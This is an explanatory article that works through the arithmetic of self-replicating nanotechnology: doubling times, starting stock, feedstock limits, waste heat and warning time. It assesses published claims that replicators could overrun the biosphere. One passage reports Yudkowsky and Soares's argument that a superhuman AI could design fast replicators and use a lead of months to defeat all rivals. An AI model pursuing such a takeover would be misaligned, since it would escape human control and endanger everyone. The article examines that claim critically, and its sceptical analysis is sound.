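# Self-Replicating Nanotechnology: Doubling Times, Starting Stock and the Speed of a Takeover

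## What is claimed about self-replicating nanotechnology

Self-replicating nanotechnology is a proposed class of machines, with working parts the size of molecules, that could build complete copies of themselves. Nobody has built one, but engineers and futurists have argued about the idea for forty years because the number of such machines would grow exponentially. In theory, repeated doubling would turn a speck too small to see into a mass greater than the output of any industry. Some writers conclude that the machines could overrun the living world, or give control of it to whoever directed them, before anyone had time to react.

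That conclusion depends on sound arithmetic and on several assumptions about how long each doubling takes, how much working machinery exists at the start, what the machines consume and when they run out of it, and how soon people notice. Almost all the serious disagreement is about the assumptions.

### Molecular manufacturing, replicators and nanofactories

Ordinary chemistry makes molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until some react. Molecular manufacturing is a proposed way to build products by placing molecules precisely. A tiny machine would hold a reactive molecule, move it to a chosen spot and press it there until a bond formed. Many writers call this atomically precise manufacturing, the term used in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

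Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) cites the ribosome as a proof of principle. The proof is limited because ribosomes join only amino acids, while the proposals mostly concern stiff materials such as diamond. K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who developed the idea, wrote in 1986 that his machines "will not be able to build everything that could exist", a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) cite in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a long survey of the field.

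A replicator is a machine, or a set of machines working together, that can build a complete copy of itself. A 3D printer that prints its own plastic brackets is not a replicator if someone has to buy the motors and circuit boards. Drexler's 1986 description, which Freitas and Merkle quote at length, includes a mechanical arm that puts molecules in place, a tape that holds the instructions, a reader that translates the instructions into arm movements, and devices that prepare chemicals for use as parts and fuel. A complete copy must include all of these components. The material a replicator consumes to build copies is called its feedstock.

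A nanofactory is a proposed fixed machine, desktop-sized or larger, that makes products from supplied chemicals. It could also make more nanofactories, which would make it a replicator. *What is a Nanofactory?*, a web page from the Nanofactory Collaboration, a loose network of researchers around Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, lists the machine's requirements as simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas, propane or acetylene, small amounts of a few other elements, electrical power and cooling. Drexler's 1992 design takes in a solution of small organic molecules, sorts them, and passes them through ten stages of progressively larger machines to produce an object of about a kilogram in about an hour.

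A free-living replicator would find its own feedstock and energy in the environment, as a bacterium or a weed does, and its copies would do the same. The scenario popularly known as "grey goo" involves this kind of replicator.

### Why the supplier matters

The two machines could pose very different dangers even if they had the same doubling time, which is the time it takes the total mass of replicators to double.

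A thousand-tonne stock of nanofactories would need at least another thousand tonnes of feedstock to double, and at least two thousand for the doubling after that. Someone would have to extract, purify and deliver the feedstock gas, and generate the electricity. Past a fairly modest size, exponential growth in nanofactories would therefore look like an industrial boom, dependent on suppliers and pipelines, and people who wanted to stop it could cut off the gas. A government, company or AI system that already controlled the supply could keep it running, but such an actor would have considerable power before the first doubling.

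A free-living replicator can't be stopped by closing a supply valve, but it is much harder to design than a nanofactory. It must do for itself, outdoors and at the size of a microbe, everything that a refinery, power station and cooling plant do for a nanofactory. Drexler told GiveWell that his analysis of small mobile assemblers was less certain than his analysis of factory-style systems, so the technical case is weaker for the machine that people fear most.

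The two kinds of machine would also have to reach different scales to matter. Grey goo does its damage through its mass, by turning the biosphere into copies of itself. Nanofactories could matter at a far smaller scale because their effects come from what they make. The first danger GiveWell discusses is that molecular manufacturing would let people develop new weapons and produce them quickly and cheaply from a very small industrial base. A few thousand tonnes of well-chosen products might decide a war, while the same mass of grey goo would be a local disaster.

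The distinction between nanofactories and free-living replicators can also blur. Nanofactories could make solar panels, drilling equipment and chemical plants, and so depend less and less on outsiders. A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials and energy that it can supply itself. A nanofactory fed from a tank has low closure, a free-living replicator has full closure, and other systems could fall anywhere in between. Someone who owned a nanofactory might also use it to build the first free-living replicators. An argument about takeover therefore has to specify which machine is growing at each stage. Many do not, which tends to make their conclusions look stronger than they are, because they assume a machine that grows as fast as a nanofactory supplied with pure chemicals but can also feed on a forest, as a free-living replicator could.

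### How the claim developed

In 1981, Drexler described tools that could hold and position molecules. Five years later, in his popular book *Engines of Creation*, he warned that artificial "plants", with leaves no more efficient than solar cells, could crowd out real ones, and that omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) reproduces the central passage of this warning.

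The same book contains the growth calculation that later writers repeat, in which a replicator that copies itself every thousand seconds has descendants weighing a ton in less than a day. But that replicator is a supplied machine floating in a bottle of chemicals, and replication ends when the chemicals run out. The passage about the omnivorous bacteria, which are free-living, gives no replication time.

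Drexler wrote that dangerous replicators could be too tough, small and fast to stop, "at least if we make no preparation", a condition that retellings tend to omit. In 1986 he thought the catastrophe might begin with a simple laboratory accident, but by 2015, according to GiveWell, he believed it could not happen by accident and would require deliberate design.

Freitas, then a research scientist at the Texas nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to put numbers on the warning. He renamed the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the world's ecology, and began with the worst case, in which a replicator weighs about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms and takes 100 seconds to build its own mass. Living things contain both the carbon and the energy it needs, while ordinary rock has very little of either. If every finished part starts work at once and nothing interferes, the replicators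 use up all the carbon in the biosphere in about 7,600 seconds, a little over two hours.

Freitas then considered what would slow the replicators down. Drifting on the wind from one release site, they would need about a month to reach the far side of the planet. Some elements the designs need, sulphur above all, are scarce in living matter. Heat is the most important limit in his conclusions. Taking apart biomass and rebuilding it releases energy, and the faster the replicators work, the hotter the planet gets. Freitas calculated that ecophagy would take about twenty months if it were slow enough to add only about 4°C, which he took to be near the threshold for immediate detection. That is some 7,000 times longer than his first figure.

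The twenty-month figure assumes that the replicators multiply slowly enough to avoid notice. They could multiply faster, but they would then give off more heat and be easier to detect. Freitas concluded that every scenario he examined appeared to permit early detection by vigilant monitoring, in time for people to deploy defences. That conclusion depends heavily on the monitoring being vigilant and on the defences existing.

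He also expected machines capable of ecophagy to emerge only after long and purposeful effort or from deliberate experiments with artificial life. In 2000 it was hard to say who would make that effort, but writers on AI risk have since suggested that an AI might. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more capable than humans could probably design replicators that double every hour on sunlight and air. A lead of months, they argue, might then be enough to defeat all rivals. They add that their case does not depend on this, and the book's takeover story does not include it.

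Yudkowsky and Soares cite algae as evidence that such machines are possible. Algae are microscopic, run on sunlight, and in many strains double in ten to twenty hours. They show that free-living replication can work, which is hard to dispute, but they are also evidence against a takeover. If a single alga a thousandth of a millimetre wide doubled once a day without a check, its descendants would outweigh the Earth in under five months, yet algae have existed for more than a billion years without overrunning the world. A claim about artificial replicators therefore has to explain why the checks that limit algae would fail to limit them. Yudkowsky and Soares have the start of an answer in their point that an engineer can use stronger materials and better designs than evolution could reach. That leaves open whether better materials would help against a shortage of sunlight or phosphorus.

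They also dispute Freitas's figures. They think he assumed too much radiation shielding, which made his replicator too heavy, so his times are not the shortest possible. They suggest that the physical minimum for consuming the biosphere from one replicator might be three hours or thirty days, but is "almost surely not three years". They present this range as a guess. Its upper end is 240 times its lower end, a difference that matters greatly to anyone trying to respond.

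### Whether any such machine exists

As of December 2026, there is no general-purpose artificial replicator of this kind, free-living or fixed, and no working nanofactory. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic retrospective from that month, says the nanofactory "remains a long-term goal". *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (Future Timeline, 2026) describes Drexler's vision as "far from reality".

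Laboratories can place molecules one at a time. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that does so. The work closest to Drexler's method is *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026), which Freitas and Merkle co-authored. The largest pattern it shows contains 18 carbon atoms, whereas Freitas's minimal replicator would need about 70 million atoms of several elements. The plans are also at an early stage. Freitas and Merkle's *Nanofactory Roadmap* lists three reports (a research proposal and two surveys of tools) that were originally dated between 2008 and 2010 and released in 2025.

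None of this settles whether anyone could eventually build a replicator. GiveWell found no scientific consensus on the feasibility of molecular manufacturing. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speeds and error rates of such systems. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and reported no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that the machines were possible. Every doubling time quoted for a machine of this kind is a design calculation, and the only measured doubling times are those of living things.

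### What a judge of the claim has to ask

To test a claim that replicators would take over in hours or weeks, a reader can ask six questions about it in order.

1. How many doublings lie between the initial stock and the target mass? The initial stock is the mass of working replicators in existence when exponential growth begins, and the target mass is the mass of replicators or products that the aim requires. The claimant's own figures will do for a first count.

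2. How long does each doubling take? Multiplied by the number of doublings, this gives the time the growth would need if nothing slowed it down. A time that holds for pure feedstock in a tank may not hold for leaf litter.

3. Where does the initial stock come from? Freitas's calculation starts with one finished machine that works. The months or years that somebody spends on getting to that machine belong in the timetable, and people may notice the effort.

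4. Where does growth stop being exponential? Feedstock, energy, waste heat and the time it takes to spread all set limits, and a nanofactory will usually meet different ones from a free-living replicator.

5. How much is enough? Consuming the biosphere takes about 10¹⁵ kilograms of replicators on Freitas's figures. Winning a war, or holding a government to ransom, might take very much less, and a smaller target means fewer doublings.

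6. How much warning would people get? Warning time runs from the moment people detect the growing stock to the moment it reaches its target mass. It has to be longer than the response time, which is the time people need, once they have noticed, to stop the growth.

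## Counting the doublings between the initial stock and the target mass

How long unchecked exponential growth takes depends on how many times the stock has to double and how long each doubling takes. *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, a 2021 proposal for factories that astronauts would run on other worlds, names a seed mass and a doubling time as the two factors. It counts a factory as doubled when its mass, energy production and output of machines have all doubled, even if it has not produced an exact copy of itself.

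Suppose a stock starts at mass M₀ and doubles every T hours. After one doubling it weighs 2 × M₀, after two it weighs 4 × M₀, and after n doublings it weighs 2ⁿ × M₀. Growth is complete when that equals the target mass M. The number of doublings this takes is the base-2 logarithm of M/M₀, written log₂(M/M₀), so

growth time = T × log₂(M/M₀)

The number of doublings needed depends only on the ratio of the target mass to the initial stock. Ten doublings multiply a mass by 1,024, so each thousandfold increase takes about ten. A gram of replicators becomes a tonne after about 20 doublings, and growing from a tonne to a million tonnes also takes about 20.

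Biologists use the same relationship for colonies of bacteria. *Fundamental Scaling Relationships in Additive Manufacturing* (2023) applies it to an imaginary colony of 100 cells that doubles every 30 minutes, and finds that the colony could fill a cubic metre in about 24 hours. If each cell is a ball with a radius of five thousandths of a millimetre, the colony needs 44 doublings to fill that volume. These would take 22 hours, close to the published figure. The paper also gives doubling times of 17 hours for a mammalian tumour and about 300 hours for bamboo. At those rates, 44 doublings would take a month for the tumour and a year and a half for the bamboo. Complex organisms grow far more slowly than the formula allows, partly because they lay down structural material that isn't alive.

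### When a new copy starts work

Replication time is the time a replicator takes to build its own mass. It equals the doubling time if each copy stays idle until it is complete and then starts building immediately. Freitas calls this discrete replication.

A factory could grow faster by switching on each new lathe as soon as it could run, and Freitas and Merkle calculate how much faster. Suppose new parts start work halfway through each replication time. The original machine has built half a copy by then, and that half starts building too. At the end of the replication time, the original has finished the copy and the early half has added a quarter of another machine, for a total of 2.25 machines instead of 2. With three start times in each period the total is 2.37, and with four it is 2.44. As the intervals shrink, the total approaches e, about 2.718. Similarly, a bank that paid 100% interest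 once a year would double a deposit, while one that added the interest continuously would multiply it by 2.718.

Freitas's paper on ecophagy uses the continuous version:

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

Here t is the elapsed time and τ is the replication time. The stock doubles when e^(t/τ) = 2, or t = 0.693τ. A machine that builds its own mass in 100 seconds has a doubling time of 69 seconds if every part starts work immediately, and 100 seconds if copies start work only once they are complete.

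Whether replication is discrete or continuous greatly affects the number of machines at a given moment. After 20 replication times, discrete replication turns one machine into about a million, and continuous replication turns it into about 485 million. The difference matters much less for the time needed to reach a fixed target. In Freitas's worst case, the stock grows from 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms to 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, a ratio of about 7 × 10³². The natural logarithm of that ratio is 75.6, so continuous replication with a replication time of 100 seconds takes 7,560 seconds, which Freitas rounds to 7,600. Discrete replication takes 109 doublings of 100 seconds each, or about three hours instead of two. Freitas thought discrete replication would usually be preferable in practice because it is simpler, so his two-hour figure assumes faster growth than is likely, even before heat or distance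 slows the replicators.

Copies might also need time to mature, like the rabbits in Fibonacci's puzzle. If every new machine has to wait one full replication time before it can build anything, the doubling time rises to 1.44 replication times, and 20 replication times yield only about ten thousand machines. If a claim gives a replication time without saying when copies start work, the doubling time is therefore uncertain by a factor of at least two. A stated doubling time already accounts for when copies start work, so multiplying it by 0.69 counts the speedup twice.

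### Drexler's replicator in a bottle

Drexler's 1986 calculation, which Freitas and Merkle reproduce, uses discrete replication. He estimated that a replicator's parts would contain fewer than 150 million atoms, then assumed a billion to leave a wide margin for error. A machine that places a million atoms per second needs 1,000 seconds to place a billion.

Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so a machine that takes 1,000 seconds to copy itself can build 36 copies working alone. If the copies also build copies, the population doubles 36 times and reaches 2³⁶, or about 68.7 billion, so Drexler's "over 68 billion" is correct.

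After ten hours, the 68 billion machines would together weigh about 1.4 milligrams, less than a sesame seed, because the billion carbon atoms in each weigh only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kilograms. Growing from a single machine of this mass to a tonne takes 65.4 doublings, or about 18 hours, in line with Drexler's "less than a day". Freitas's machine is about a twelfth as heavy, so with the same doubling time it would need 69 doublings, or 19 hours, only about an hour longer. Drexler's machines would outweigh the Earth after 38 hours if nothing ran out, but they are in a bottle, which limits their supplies.

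In a later version of the example, also in Freitas and Merkle, a copy takes less than 15 minutes and one device becomes trillions in little more than ten hours. Ten hours contain 40 periods of 15 minutes, and 2⁴⁰ is 1.1 trillion, so this figure is also correct. The copying time is only a tenth shorter than in the 1986 version, yet after ten hours there are 16 times as many machines. The number of replicators at a given hour is therefore much more sensitive to the doubling time than the time needed to reach a given mass, which falls by only a tenth when each doubling is a tenth shorter.

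### What a larger initial stock saves

The time replicators need to reach a total mass of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, Freitas's figure for a converted biosphere, depends on the initial stock and the doubling time as follows.

| Initial stock | Doublings needed | Doubling every 1,000 seconds | Doubling every day | Doubling every week | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One machine (1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg) | 109.1 | 30 hours | 109 days | 25 months | 109 years |
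| 1 milligram | 70.0 | 19 hours | 70 days | 16 months | 70 years |
| 1 kilogram | 50.1 | 14 hours | 50 days | 12 months | 50 years |
| 100 tonnes | 33.5 | 9 hours | 33 days | 8 months | 33 years |

Starting with a hundred tonnes instead of Freitas's single machine increases the initial stock by a factor of about 6 × 10²² but cuts the growth time by only about 70%. Each thousandfold increase in the initial stock saves about ten doublings, which take under three hours if the stock doubles every 1,000 seconds and ten years if it doubles every year.

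The initial stock therefore matters most when doubling is slow. With a doubling time of 1,000 seconds, starting with a kilogram instead of a milligram saves only five and a half hours, so the exact starting amount is hardly worth debating. With a doubling time of a year, it saves 20 years.

A stock of 100 tonnes that doubles once a year resembles a real proposal for a lunar factory. Freitas (1981) described the design, which came from a NASA summer study the year before and would grow from a 100-ton seed. Freitas and Merkle put its replication time at one year and say the study chose 100 tons partly because NASA could plausibly launch that much. A 100-kilogram seed, even if it could double as fast, would have taken ten years longer to grow into the same factory.

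Growth that appears to come from a larger starting mass can also have another cause. *Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) estimates that 12 tonnes of equipment sent to the Moon could grow to 156 tonnes, and that 41 tonnes could grow to as much as 40,000. The larger result is about 256 times the smaller one, a difference of eight doublings. The extra launch mass accounts for fewer than two of them. The 41-tonne case also assumes faster manufacturing, which must account for the rest.

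The doubling time can vary far more than the number of doublings. In *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, J. Storrs Hall of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing compared how soon two deliberately extreme designs could reach a total rate of 10²⁰ assembly reactions per second. The simple design, a single robot arm that copies itself in 28 hours, needs 60 doublings and takes 69 days. The complex design, a miniature factory that copies itself in 2 milliseconds, needs only 17 doublings because each machine does far more work, and it takes 34 milliseconds. The doubling times differ by a factor of 50 million, and the number of doublings by a factor of 3.5.

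In the same discussion of replication times, Freitas and Merkle miscalculate one of their two estimates for a millionfold expansion, which takes 20 doublings. They correctly give 2 to 20 years for ordinary industrial machinery, which has a replication time of months to a year. For replicators that take 1,000 seconds, they give 200,000 seconds, or about two and a half days. The correct figure is 20 times 1,000, or 20,000 seconds, which is about five and a half hours, so their estimate is ten times too long.

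### When the doubling time changes during growth

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If the doubling times vary, the total growth time is their sum, which can be very different from the formula's result.

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note about robots that build robots, starts with about 100,000 humanoid robots and estimates that the Earth could power 10¹⁴ of them. That is a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. If each doubling took a year, roughly the note's estimate for the first one, the whole expansion would take 30 years.

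However, Forethought expects growth to speed up, because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more. It estimates that the growth rate doubles after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. If the rate doubles after every three, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, the next three take nine months, and all 30 take six years. If the rate doubles after every five, all 30 take just under ten years. In both cases, the early doublings take most of the time, when there are still few robots.

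Acceleration also reduces the time saved by a larger initial stock. If someone began with a thousand times as many robots, but the first doubling still took a year and the manufacturers still had all their learning to do, they would skip only the last ten doublings, which are the quickest. With the growth rate doubling after every three doublings, this would save about three weeks, compared with ten years if the doubling time stayed constant. The larger stock would save much more time if the experience of building it had already shortened the doubling time.

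Hall describes a similar acceleration with replicators. A first design spends about 100 hours building a second that works twice as fast, the second spends 50 hours building a third, and so on. The total never exceeds about 200 hours, however many designs there are. But Hall points out that somebody has to have all the designs ready almost at once, so the speed of the design work limits how fast the process can go.

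### When the target is a product

If the owners of replicators want them to make something else, the machines have to stop copying themselves at some point and start on that job. Stopping too early leaves few machines to do the job, so it goes slowly, while stopping too late wastes time on building machines that hardly get used. Hall calculated that the best time to switch is when the total size of the replicators reaches 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the size of the job, with both measured by the number of assembly operations needed to build them.

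He gives the example of a simple replicator that copies itself in 28 hours and has to build a machine 200,000 times its own size. Working alone, it would need more than 600 years. If it first goes through 17 doublings, which take 472 hours, the resulting 131,072 replicators can build the machine together in another 42 hours, for a total of 21 and a half days. This total exceeds the formula's time for growing a stock of replicators as large as the product by less than one doubling time. If the products are about as hard to build per kilogram as the replicators, a reader who knows only the products' mass can therefore estimate the total time by putting that mass into the formula and adding one doubling time.

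### Why the size of the target makes little difference

Each doubling adds as much mass as the stock already contains, so nearly all the mass is produced near the end. Ten doublings before it reaches the target mass, the stock is 1/1,024 of that mass, and those ten doublings produce the remaining 99.9%.

If the stock grows from one of Freitas's machines to a converted biosphere at a constant doubling time, it weighs 45 grams, about as much as a golf ball, halfway through that time. It passes a kilogram at the 59th doubling. With ten doublings left, it weighs about 1.2 billion tonnes, only a thousandth of the target. A constant doubling time is hardest to believe for these late doublings. In one of Freitas's examples, waste heat begins to slow the replicators with about 17 doublings left.

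Because a doubling near the end adds so much, a large error in the target mass makes only a small difference to the growth time. Freitas estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. In *The biomass distribution on Earth*, Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018) took a census of all the kingdoms of life and estimated about 550 billion tonnes, half as much. Halving the target removes one doubling. If the stock doubles every 1,000 seconds, the replicators finish 17 minutes sooner, after about 30 hours of growth. If it doubles every year, they finish after 108 years instead of 109.

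The remaining uncertainty matters even less. Bar-On and colleagues think their total could be wrong by a factor of about 1.7 in either direction, which is less than one doubling. They also report that the world's plant biomass has roughly halved since before human civilisation began, so replicators released before that decline would have needed about one more doubling to consume it.

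## Estimating how long one doubling takes

Published replication times for proposed machines range from two milliseconds, for Hall's miniature factory, to more than fifty years, for a 443-tonne space probe listed by Freitas and Merkle. There is no molecular replicator to time, so people calculate the figure from a design, use the replication times of living things, or derive it from statistics on existing industry.

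### Atoms per second and joules per kilogram

The usual calculation for a design divides the number of atoms in the machine by the number it can place each second. This gives the time assembly would take if the right molecule were always at hand and no placement failed.

Another calculation uses energy:

replication time = energy needed to build a kilogram of replicator ÷ power used by each kilogram of replicator

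Suppose it takes 100 megajoules (100 million joules) to build a kilogram of machinery, and each kilogram of working machinery runs on 1,000 watts, or 1,000 joules per second. Replication then takes 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours.

A machine needs time to place all the atoms in a copy, and time to take in the energy for the job and get rid of the waste heat. The longer of these two times sets the minimum doubling time. The best-known short estimates come from counting atoms, and some of them look much less plausible once the required power is calculated.

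### What the atom counts assume

Drexler's figure of 1,000 seconds has two origins. He derived it in 1986 from an atom count for the replicator in a bottle. Freitas takes the same number from Drexler's 1992 technical book, *Nanosystems*, where it is the time a many-stage factory would need to make its own mass. However, Phoenix's *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (2003) gives that factory's replication time as one hour. Writers who know the field therefore differ by a factor of 3.6 even on a single well-known design.

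Freitas estimated that a machine that did nothing except copy itself would need at least about 100 seconds per copy. He started from Drexler's design for a robot arm, which has about 4 million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. The arm's tip moves at a centimetre per second and travels ten nanometres (ten millionths of a millimetre) for each placement, so it makes a million placements per second. Two such arms and a simple onboard computer contain about 70 million atoms. One arm would place that many in 70 seconds and two would take 35, so Freitas's minimum allows only a little extra time.

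In principle the arm could swing a hundred times faster, which would cut the replication time to about a second. Freitas called this "probably unachievable". Energy losses rise steeply with speed and heat the machine. Hot parts shake and make mistakes, and a machine that has to place 70 million atoms can't tolerate many errors. Freitas gives the example of a tiny force sensor that misreads 0.2% of the time at room temperature, 3% at about 230°C and 16% at about 730°C.

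A fast arm doesn't guarantee fast assembly either. Hall's simple robot makes a million movements per second, as Freitas's does, but Hall gears the arm down so that each movement is small compared with the other errors in its position. The robot completes only about a hundred reactions per second and takes 28 hours to copy itself, a thousand times as long as Freitas's figure.

All these times also assume pure feedstock. A replicator that feeds on natural material is limited by whichever element is scarcest relative to its needs. Sulphur makes up 4% to 8% of the designs Freitas examined but only 0.2% of the human body, and he estimates that this shortage could make replication 19 to 41 times slower. His 100 seconds would become about 30 to 70 minutes. A designer might find a substitute for sulphur, but applying the 100-second figure to a replicator that feeds on leaves assumes that one has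 already been found.

An atom count is therefore best treated as a way to estimate the minimum doubling time for a design with a particular arm and number of atoms. It doesn't show how much longer the real machine would take.

### The price of speed

Drexler estimated that building carbon-rich products would release about 100 MJ of heat per kilogram if the designers made no special effort to save energy. A tonne of replicators that builds another tonne would then release 100 billion joules however long it takes, so faster replication would release more heat per second.

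| Time to build own mass | Heat from one tonne at 100 MJ/kg | Heat from one tonne at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 1 gigawatt | 1 megawatt |
| 1,000 seconds | 100 megawatts | 100 kilowatts |
| 1 hour | 28 megawatts | 28 kilowatts |
| 1 day | 1.2 megawatts | 1.2 kilowatts |
| 1 week | 165 kilowatts | 165 watts |
| 1 year | 3.2 kilowatts | 3.2 watts |

About half a cubic metre of these replicators would give off a gigawatt, the output of a large power station, or a million watts per kilogram. Dry material of the kind Freitas considers warms by one degree for every 800 joules per kilogram, so an uncooled heap of replicators would heat up by more than 1,000 degrees in a second. Single replicators scattered through air or water would lose heat far more easily, but replicators multiplying on a pile of food would soon crowd together.

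In one of his examples, Freitas combines a replication time of 100 seconds with an energy requirement of 100 MJ per kilogram. A replicator that built its own mass at that rate would need about 2 × 10⁹ watts per cubic metre. Freitas writes that nanomachine designs typically use between 10⁵ and 10⁹ watts per cubic metre, and living things between 10² and 10⁶. The replicator would therefore need twice the top of his range for machines and 2,000 times the top of his range for life.

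More efficient chemistry would ease the problem. Drexler claimed that the energy needed could in theory fall to 0.1 MJ per kilogram if every step were reliable and nearly reversible, so that the machine recovered almost all the energy it put in. This would cut the heat in the table by a factor of a thousand. Freitas knew of no design that could do this. He thought early machines probably wouldn't be much more efficient than enzymes, which have had billions of years to improve, and he calculated that photosynthesis worldwide uses about 38 MJ for each kilogram of carbon it turns into living matter. He thought omnivorous replicators would probably be among the less efficient machines, because they would have to process so many different substances.

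The doubling time of a solar-powered replicator is limited by how fast it can collect energy. Freitas considers a spherical replicator that drifts in the air and has a radius of 1,000 nanometres. At 100 MJ per kilogram, it takes a little under a millionth of a joule to build. If it converts a tenth of the light that falls on half of its cross-section into useful energy, it collects that much in roughly 4 to 15 hours, depending on the strength of the sun. Gathering enough carbon from the air also takes more than three hours. Smaller replicators are quicker, because halving the radius cuts the weight by a factor of eight but the area that catches light by only a factor of four. They are also more vulnerable to ultraviolet light, and Freitas settles on a radius of 275 nanometres, most of it shielding. At that size, his formula gives between one and four hours.

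Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could probably design replicators that double every hour on sunlight and air. That doubling time is close to the fast end of Freitas's range, so his figures don't refute it. However, such replicators would grow only in daylight.

### A nanofactory that copies itself overnight

Phoenix, then research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, worked out the time and power for one design. He assumed a working fabricator, a machine 200 nanometres across that can build things of its own size and complexity, and asked how to combine about 2 × 10¹⁷ of them into a factory roughly a metre wide.

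Each fabricator makes one block about as large as itself. Bigger machinery joins eight blocks into a larger one, then eight of those into a still larger one, and so on, until the factory delivers a product weighing about 4 kilograms. Moving and joining the blocks takes only seconds, so a production cycle lasts about as long as a fabricator takes to make one block.

Phoenix based his estimate of that time on an earlier design by Ralph Merkle, which needed 28 hours to place a billion atoms. The design was slow because it received instructions as pressure pulses through a fluid, and Merkle calculated that the mechanism itself could run ten times faster. Phoenix therefore assumed a cycle of three hours, which he called "plausible, though not defensible". A solid block holds about 1.4 billion atoms, so at that speed it would take closer to four hours. Merkle also told him that a further tenfold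 increase "should work if you're careful", which would shorten the cycle to about 15 minutes, but Phoenix thought this might be too aggressive.

The factory weighs 9.4 kilograms without its coolant, so it takes two or three cycles to produce its own mass. Radiation would damage some parts during the work, and getting around the damage takes an extra cycle. Phoenix concludes that the factory could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours, and build a factory twice its size in five or six, or 15 to 18 hours. Freitas and Merkle quote the 12-hour figure. The figure of 15 hours sometimes given for this design most likely refers to the larger factory. Capacity grows at about the same rate whether the factory copies itself or builds one twice its size. In the second case the original factory is still there, so total capacity triples in 15 to 18 hours, which is equivalent to doubling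 every 9 to 11 hours.

Phoenix allowed 500 MJ per kilogram of product, five times Drexler's figure, to cover friction, chemistry, computing and a safety margin. The factory, which weighs less than a car tyre, would then give off about 200 kilowatts of heat while it ran. Cooling it would take nearly two litres per second of a fluid carrying tiny capsules of ice. With 15-minute cycles, it would give off about 2.4 megawatts and need 20 litres of coolant per second.

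The most useful result in Phoenix's paper is the ratio of the factory's copying time to the fabricator's. A factory made only of active fabricators would copy itself in one fabricator cycle. Spare fabricators, computers, walls, lifting gear and radiation damage raise this to three or four cycles. The ratio would hold whether a cycle took three hours or three weeks, and nobody knows which is closer because nobody has built the fabricator. The blogger selenite0, who critiqued the paper, thought the basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting equipment and would never copy itself as fast as Phoenix described.

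### How fast living things manage it

Fast-growing bacteria divide every 15 to 20 minutes, and one species, *Vibrio natriegens*, takes just under ten in a rich broth. These times were measured on complete replicators, which is impossible for a machine that exists only as a design, and they make replication in minutes hard to dismiss as physically absurd. But bacteria grow this fast only with the right temperature, acidity and food. *Escherichia coli*, the standard laboratory bacterium, divides every 20 minutes in a warm broth of sugar and protein fragments, which spare the cell much of the chemistry it would need to grow from simpler ingredients.

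Bacteria also build themselves from material that takes less energy to make than diamond. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (2025) gives a typical yield for single-celled organisms of a ten-thousandth of a gram per joule, or 10 MJ per kilogram. Figures in England (2012), *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, imply that fast-growing *E. coli* release about 5 MJ of heat per kilogram of dry cell. At one division every 20 minutes, that is 4 to 8 kilowatts per kilogram. A replicator that needed 100 MJ per kilogram and used power at the same rate would take three to seven hours to copy itself. To match the bacterium's 20 minutes, it would have to handle ten to twenty times as much power per kilogram.

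Freitas and Merkle plotted replication time against mass for 126 species and nine artificial systems, some real and some proposed. They found that the time rises roughly with the fourth root of the mass, so a replicator 10,000 times as heavy takes about ten times as long to copy itself. Their trend line gives 53 minutes for something with the mass of a bacterium and about a year for something that weighs ten kilograms. The proposals for large conventional machines, such as the 100-ton lunar factory with its replication time of a year, lie within about a factor of ten of the line.

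The molecular designs do not follow this line. At the mass of Freitas's 100-second machine, the line gives about 11 minutes, so he assumed replication six times faster than life. Phoenix's factory is, on paper, 700 to 1,000 times faster than the line gives for its weight, because it works like a colony of microbes side by side, each building something its own size, whereas a ten-kilogram animal has to grow up. It is reasonable to expect small machinery to be quick, because a small arm moving at the same speed as a large one has less distance to travel. Freitas and Merkle thought molecular replicators might eventually be ten to a hundred times more efficient than organisms of the same size, though they would use more power. They also calculated that an assembler of their own design would have to become at least a thousand times faster to match biology.

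For animals, doubling time can be shorter than replication time, because one parent has many young. Forethought gives the example of fruit flies, which take about a week to grow from egg to adult but lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survived, a pair would become 202 flies in eight days, an average doubling time of little more than a day. Rats double in about six weeks under good conditions. Machines could also double faster than they replicate if one factory built many others at once, but this would require a higher total rate of production. The new factories would also need a source of material, as maggots need food to grow.

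Laboratory replicators are much simpler. England discusses a self-copying RNA molecule, made by other researchers, with a doubling time of one hour. Each copy requires only one new bond because the experimenters supply the halves ready-made. Freitas and Merkle include a LEGO robot that assembles copies of itself. Its replication time is far below their trend line for its size, which they attribute partly to its simplicity. Replication time also depends on how many parts a machine has and how much of the manufacturing it does itself, so a quick copy made from prepared parts is weak evidence of how fast a machine could replicate starting from gas or soil.

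### Looking for a physical minimum

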